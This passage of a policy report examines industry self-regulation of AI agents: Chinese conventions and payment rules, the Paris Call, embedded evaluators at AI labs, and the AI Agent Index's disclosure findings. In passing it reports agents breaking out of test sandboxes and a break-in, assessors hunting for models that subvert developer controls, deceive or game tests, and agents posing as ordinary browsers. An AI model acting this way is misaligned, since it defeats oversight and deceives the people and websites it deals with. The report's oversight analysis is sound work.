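| Company safety policy | The company | The company, sometimes with outside assessors | Bad publicity, or a fine where a law backs the policy |
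| Technical standard | Companies, through an industry body | Other companies' software | The product can't connect |
| Certification | A standards or professional body | An auditor whom the company pays | The certificate, and customers who insist on it |
| Credit rating | An industry body | The same body | A worse rating |

Platform rules can be the harshest form of self-regulation. WeChat, for example, can block an agent immediately and without a hearing. Governments sometimes write voluntary rules too, as Singapore did with its framework and China with its standards for connecting agents. Companies can ignore these government rules, but they don't control the wording.

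### Points 12 to 14 of the Implementation Opinions

Point 12 promotes outside testing. In Geopolitechs's translation, third parties would test agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance, and the results would help users choose an agent. This would help a traveller who can't tell whether a booking agent resists prompt injection. Testers would also recognise one another's results, so a provider wouldn't have to pay for the same test twice. But a provider could pick the most lenient tester, and point 12 doesn't make anyone responsible for checking the testers.

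Point 13 encourages industry associations and major companies to write joint rules on functional compliance, algorithms, intellectual property and fair competition. These companies would therefore help define fair competition in their own market. Point 13 also calls for fair user agreements that state clearly who is responsible for what.

Point 14 proposes a voluntary credit evaluation system. Industry bodies would rate developers, platforms and service providers, and penalise those that abuse technology, induce people to spend, advertise falsely or conceal defects. The translation mentions "lawful disciplinary actions" without describing them.

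A provider that conceals defects has little reason to join a voluntary rating system. Suppose 10 out of 100 providers conceal defects and stay out. If half of the 90 honest providers join, 55 providers remain outside, and only 18% of those are dishonest (10 ÷ 55), so a buyer learns little from a missing rating. If 85 honest providers join, 67% of those outside are dishonest (10 ÷ 15), and a missing rating becomes a useful warning. The system therefore needs nearly every honest provider to join. App stores could achieve that by refusing unrated agents, but joining would then hardly be voluntary.

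Zhou Yuanwei, writing in Legal Daily in December 2026, raised a similar problem with rules for agents that depend on several companies. If the hotel search tool in the Lyon booking were faulty, its developer might be unable to stop bookings already under way. The agent's provider could stop them but might not know about the fault. Zhou wants industry rules to specify who must warn whom and how the other company must respond. Zhou argues that the rules should also state how a company accepts them, because taking part in the same task doesn't amount to acceptance.

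### The Wuzhen convention

On 4 November 2026, 20 Chinese organisations released a self-discipline convention on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology drafted it with Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin, Baidu, Xiaomi and others. The academy belongs to the industry ministry and announced the convention as a way to carry out the Implementation Opinions, so the government had a large part in this self-regulation.

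The signatories make eight commitments. Four concern trust between agents, security, governance and users' rights. The other four are about building shared infrastructure, making agents work together, spreading them through industry and sharing the technology widely.

On security, the companies promise to improve risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and automatic cut-offs when something abnormal happens, according to Science and Technology Daily. They also promise to "strive" to ensure that models, plug-ins and skills come from reliable sources, and to share information about risks. 第一财经's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为* (2026) quotes a further promise to resist using agents for algorithmic exploitation and black-market business. The quoted clauses don't define "abnormal" or state how quickly a cut-off must work, so it would be hard to prove that a company had broken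 them.

The convention has no legal force, and the only check the academy announced is that signatories will accept supervision by industry organisations and the public. The public can't see whether a monitor is running on Tencent's servers. An analysis reposted by DoNews suggests three practical tests: whether users know what they have authorised, whether companies keep the key records, and whether they can find and stop a faulty action. Anyone with a phone could run the first test, but the other two require the company's cooperation.

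The convention also does little to settle the dispute over agents' access to apps. Tencent and ByteDance's Douyin both signed it, promising to lower the barriers between agents in an orderly way, through equal negotiation and with respect for each party's legitimate rights. Tencent's WeChat could keep refusing access to ByteDance's Doubao assistant without breaking that promise.

China's payment industry had already adopted more specific rules on 24 August. The Payment and Clearing Association of China wrote them under the central bank's guidance, Xinhua reports. Members must agree with each user what an agent may do, limit transactions, handle complaints and give customers an easy way to switch agent payments off. They should also work towards "know your agent" checks, modelled on banks' checks on customers. Before members launch agents that start payments themselves, they should report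 to the association and evaluate the service's security and ethics.

These rules would protect the Lyon traveller better than the Wuzhen convention does, because the association at least finds out what its members are about to launch. Xinhua mentions no penalties, but payment companies would be unwise to ignore rules that their supervisor, the central bank, helped to shape.

### The Paris Call

Five days after the Wuzhen convention, another group of companies and several governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine companies and nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, appears only on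 the earlier list. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral are on both.

The Paris Call covers the most powerful models, so it affects agents mainly through the models they run on. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That wording matters because lawyers still dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers tests before release. If agents broke out of another OpenAI test, the company would have promised to be able to stop them even if the Act did not apply.

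The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that has never allowed outside evaluation could therefore argue that refusing it is its existing practice. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but in Europe most of the relevant standards don't exist yet.

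*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the declaration contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it.

### Safety policies and assessors inside AI companies

Several large AI companies publish their own safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These typically describe which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards it will add when a model has them. The company writes the policy, can change it, and decides whether a model has reached a threshold. It may lose sales if it decides that a model has reached one. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, the dispute was over wording that OpenAI had written.

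Outside evaluators can reduce this conflict of interest if they have enough access. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that the commitment may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or funding, or if companies ignore their findings.

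Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the facts support it, since the main model responsible was never on sale.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*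 describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a test's scoring).

On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but concluded that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils separate commitments under a White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. Later phases may go further, but so far OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised nine weeks earlier, and the only visible penalty has been criticism.

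Apollo did obtain one valuable right, to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If it publishes a favourable report, readers can find out what OpenAI didn't let it examine.

### What agent developers disclose

Embedded assessors examine a few model developers, but most companies that sell agents build them on somebody else's model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys what companies publish about their agents. It covers 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of public information on each agent, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. They received substantive comments on only four agents.

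Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 entries on these items (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). Developers were evidently able to document their products, but they often left out information about safety.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
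| Support for MCP, the open protocol for tools | 20 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Stable identifiers that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| Some internal safety results | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, beyond its underlying model | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items. The agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information on one.

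The researchers read documents and did not test the agents, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing would look bad in the Index. The sample is small and leans towards well-known products, and companies may have improved since. Still, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had found the same shortage of safety information a year earlier, using broader criteria.

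The Index also offers a rough check on one pledge. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* summarises promises that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others made in December 2024, including rigorous testing and more transparency. A year later, Staufer and colleagues found no published safety framework from Alibaba and no documented way to stop its MobileAgent. Both may exist, but a company that had promised transparency should have made them easy to find. Alibaba has since signed the Wuzhen convention and a pact on agents and personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) reported the pact's first 31 signatories in July.

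Certificates were far more common than safety reports, and only five agents had no documented compliance standard. But popular standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 deal mainly with information security. A company can protect its servers and still sell an agent that buys the wrong ticket. Even certified companies may reveal little about their tests. HubSpot, for example, had an outside firm look for security holes in its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

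Developers adopted MCP quickly because an agent that supports it can use thousands of existing tools. The protocol was only 13 months old when the survey closed. Six agents, all business platforms, also supported the Agent2Agent protocol. No inspector has to enforce these protocols' rules, because a product that breaks them doesn't work properly.

Honest identification can hurt a developer's business because websites can easily block an agent that announces itself. Six of the 30 agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. The Linux Foundation's association for agent protocols could write a strict identification rule, but developers would have little reason to follow it unless large websites gave signed agents better access.

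### The chemical industry's experience

The chemical industry is a well-studied example of the same pattern. In December 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies in the United States, worried about public anger and new laws, launched the Responsible Care programme in 1988. Their trade association made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to cut pollution and prevent accidents, but for years the association required no outside checks and had no real penalties for members that fell behind.

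In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used a method designed to separate the programme's effect from other differences between the companies. They found that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But in a companion study, they found that the programme had reduced accidents.

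This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, agent providers should be good at preventing failures that make customers leave, such as wrong bookings. They will probably be worse at preventing harm to outsiders, such as people whose messages an agent reads in a customer's mailbox.

The association eventually required members to get certificates from outside auditors. Researchers could measure the programme's failure only because a federal law made plants report their toxic releases whether or not their owners had joined the programme. Agent providers have no comparable duty to report harm, so nobody could run the same study on the signatories of the Wuzhen convention.

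### Speed, expertise and reach

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies can write rules faster than legislators, know the technology better and operate across borders.

Self-regulation has been faster than the EU but not reliably faster than the Chinese government. The EU's AI Act dates from 2024 but won't apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027. In China, the payment association published its rules 108 days after the Implementation Opinions, and the Wuzhen convention took 180 days. The industry ministry issued its notice on phones with agents two days after the convention, and makers need the ministry's licence to sell a phone. An authority that already has suitable powers can be about as fast as an industry body, and it can enforce its rules.

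Expertise is a better argument for self-regulation. An official would struggle to write the payment association's rules without help from people who run payment systems, or to know which of OpenAI's internal tests deserve a closer look. But experts can still be careless. Some of the world's leading specialists ran the summer's hacking tests, and they wrongly believed that their sandboxes were closed.

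Companies cooperate across borders much more easily on technical protocols than on pledges. Chinese and American companies work on agent protocols in the same association, but no company signed both the Wuzhen convention and the Paris Call.

Critics worry that large companies will write rules that keep out small ones. There are signs of this in China, where companies with their own agents and app platforms helped to draft the Wuzhen convention. The payment association's members are not allowed to use exclusive deals, forced bundling or low-price subsidies to restrict users' choice. Banning exclusive deals helps newcomers, but banning subsidies could hurt them, because discounts are one of the few ways to win customers from Alipay and WeChat Pay. MCP is evidence against this worry, because it lets a small developer build one tool that works with most leading agents.

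Weak checking is the more serious objection, but legislators could deal with much of it without writing detailed technical rules. They could require every provider to publish a few of the facts that the Index looked for, such as how to stop the agent, who tested it and what they found. Industry bodies would still decide how to run the tests. An honest provider would have little extra work. A provider that had tested nothing would have to admit it or risk punishment under existing consumer law for lying.
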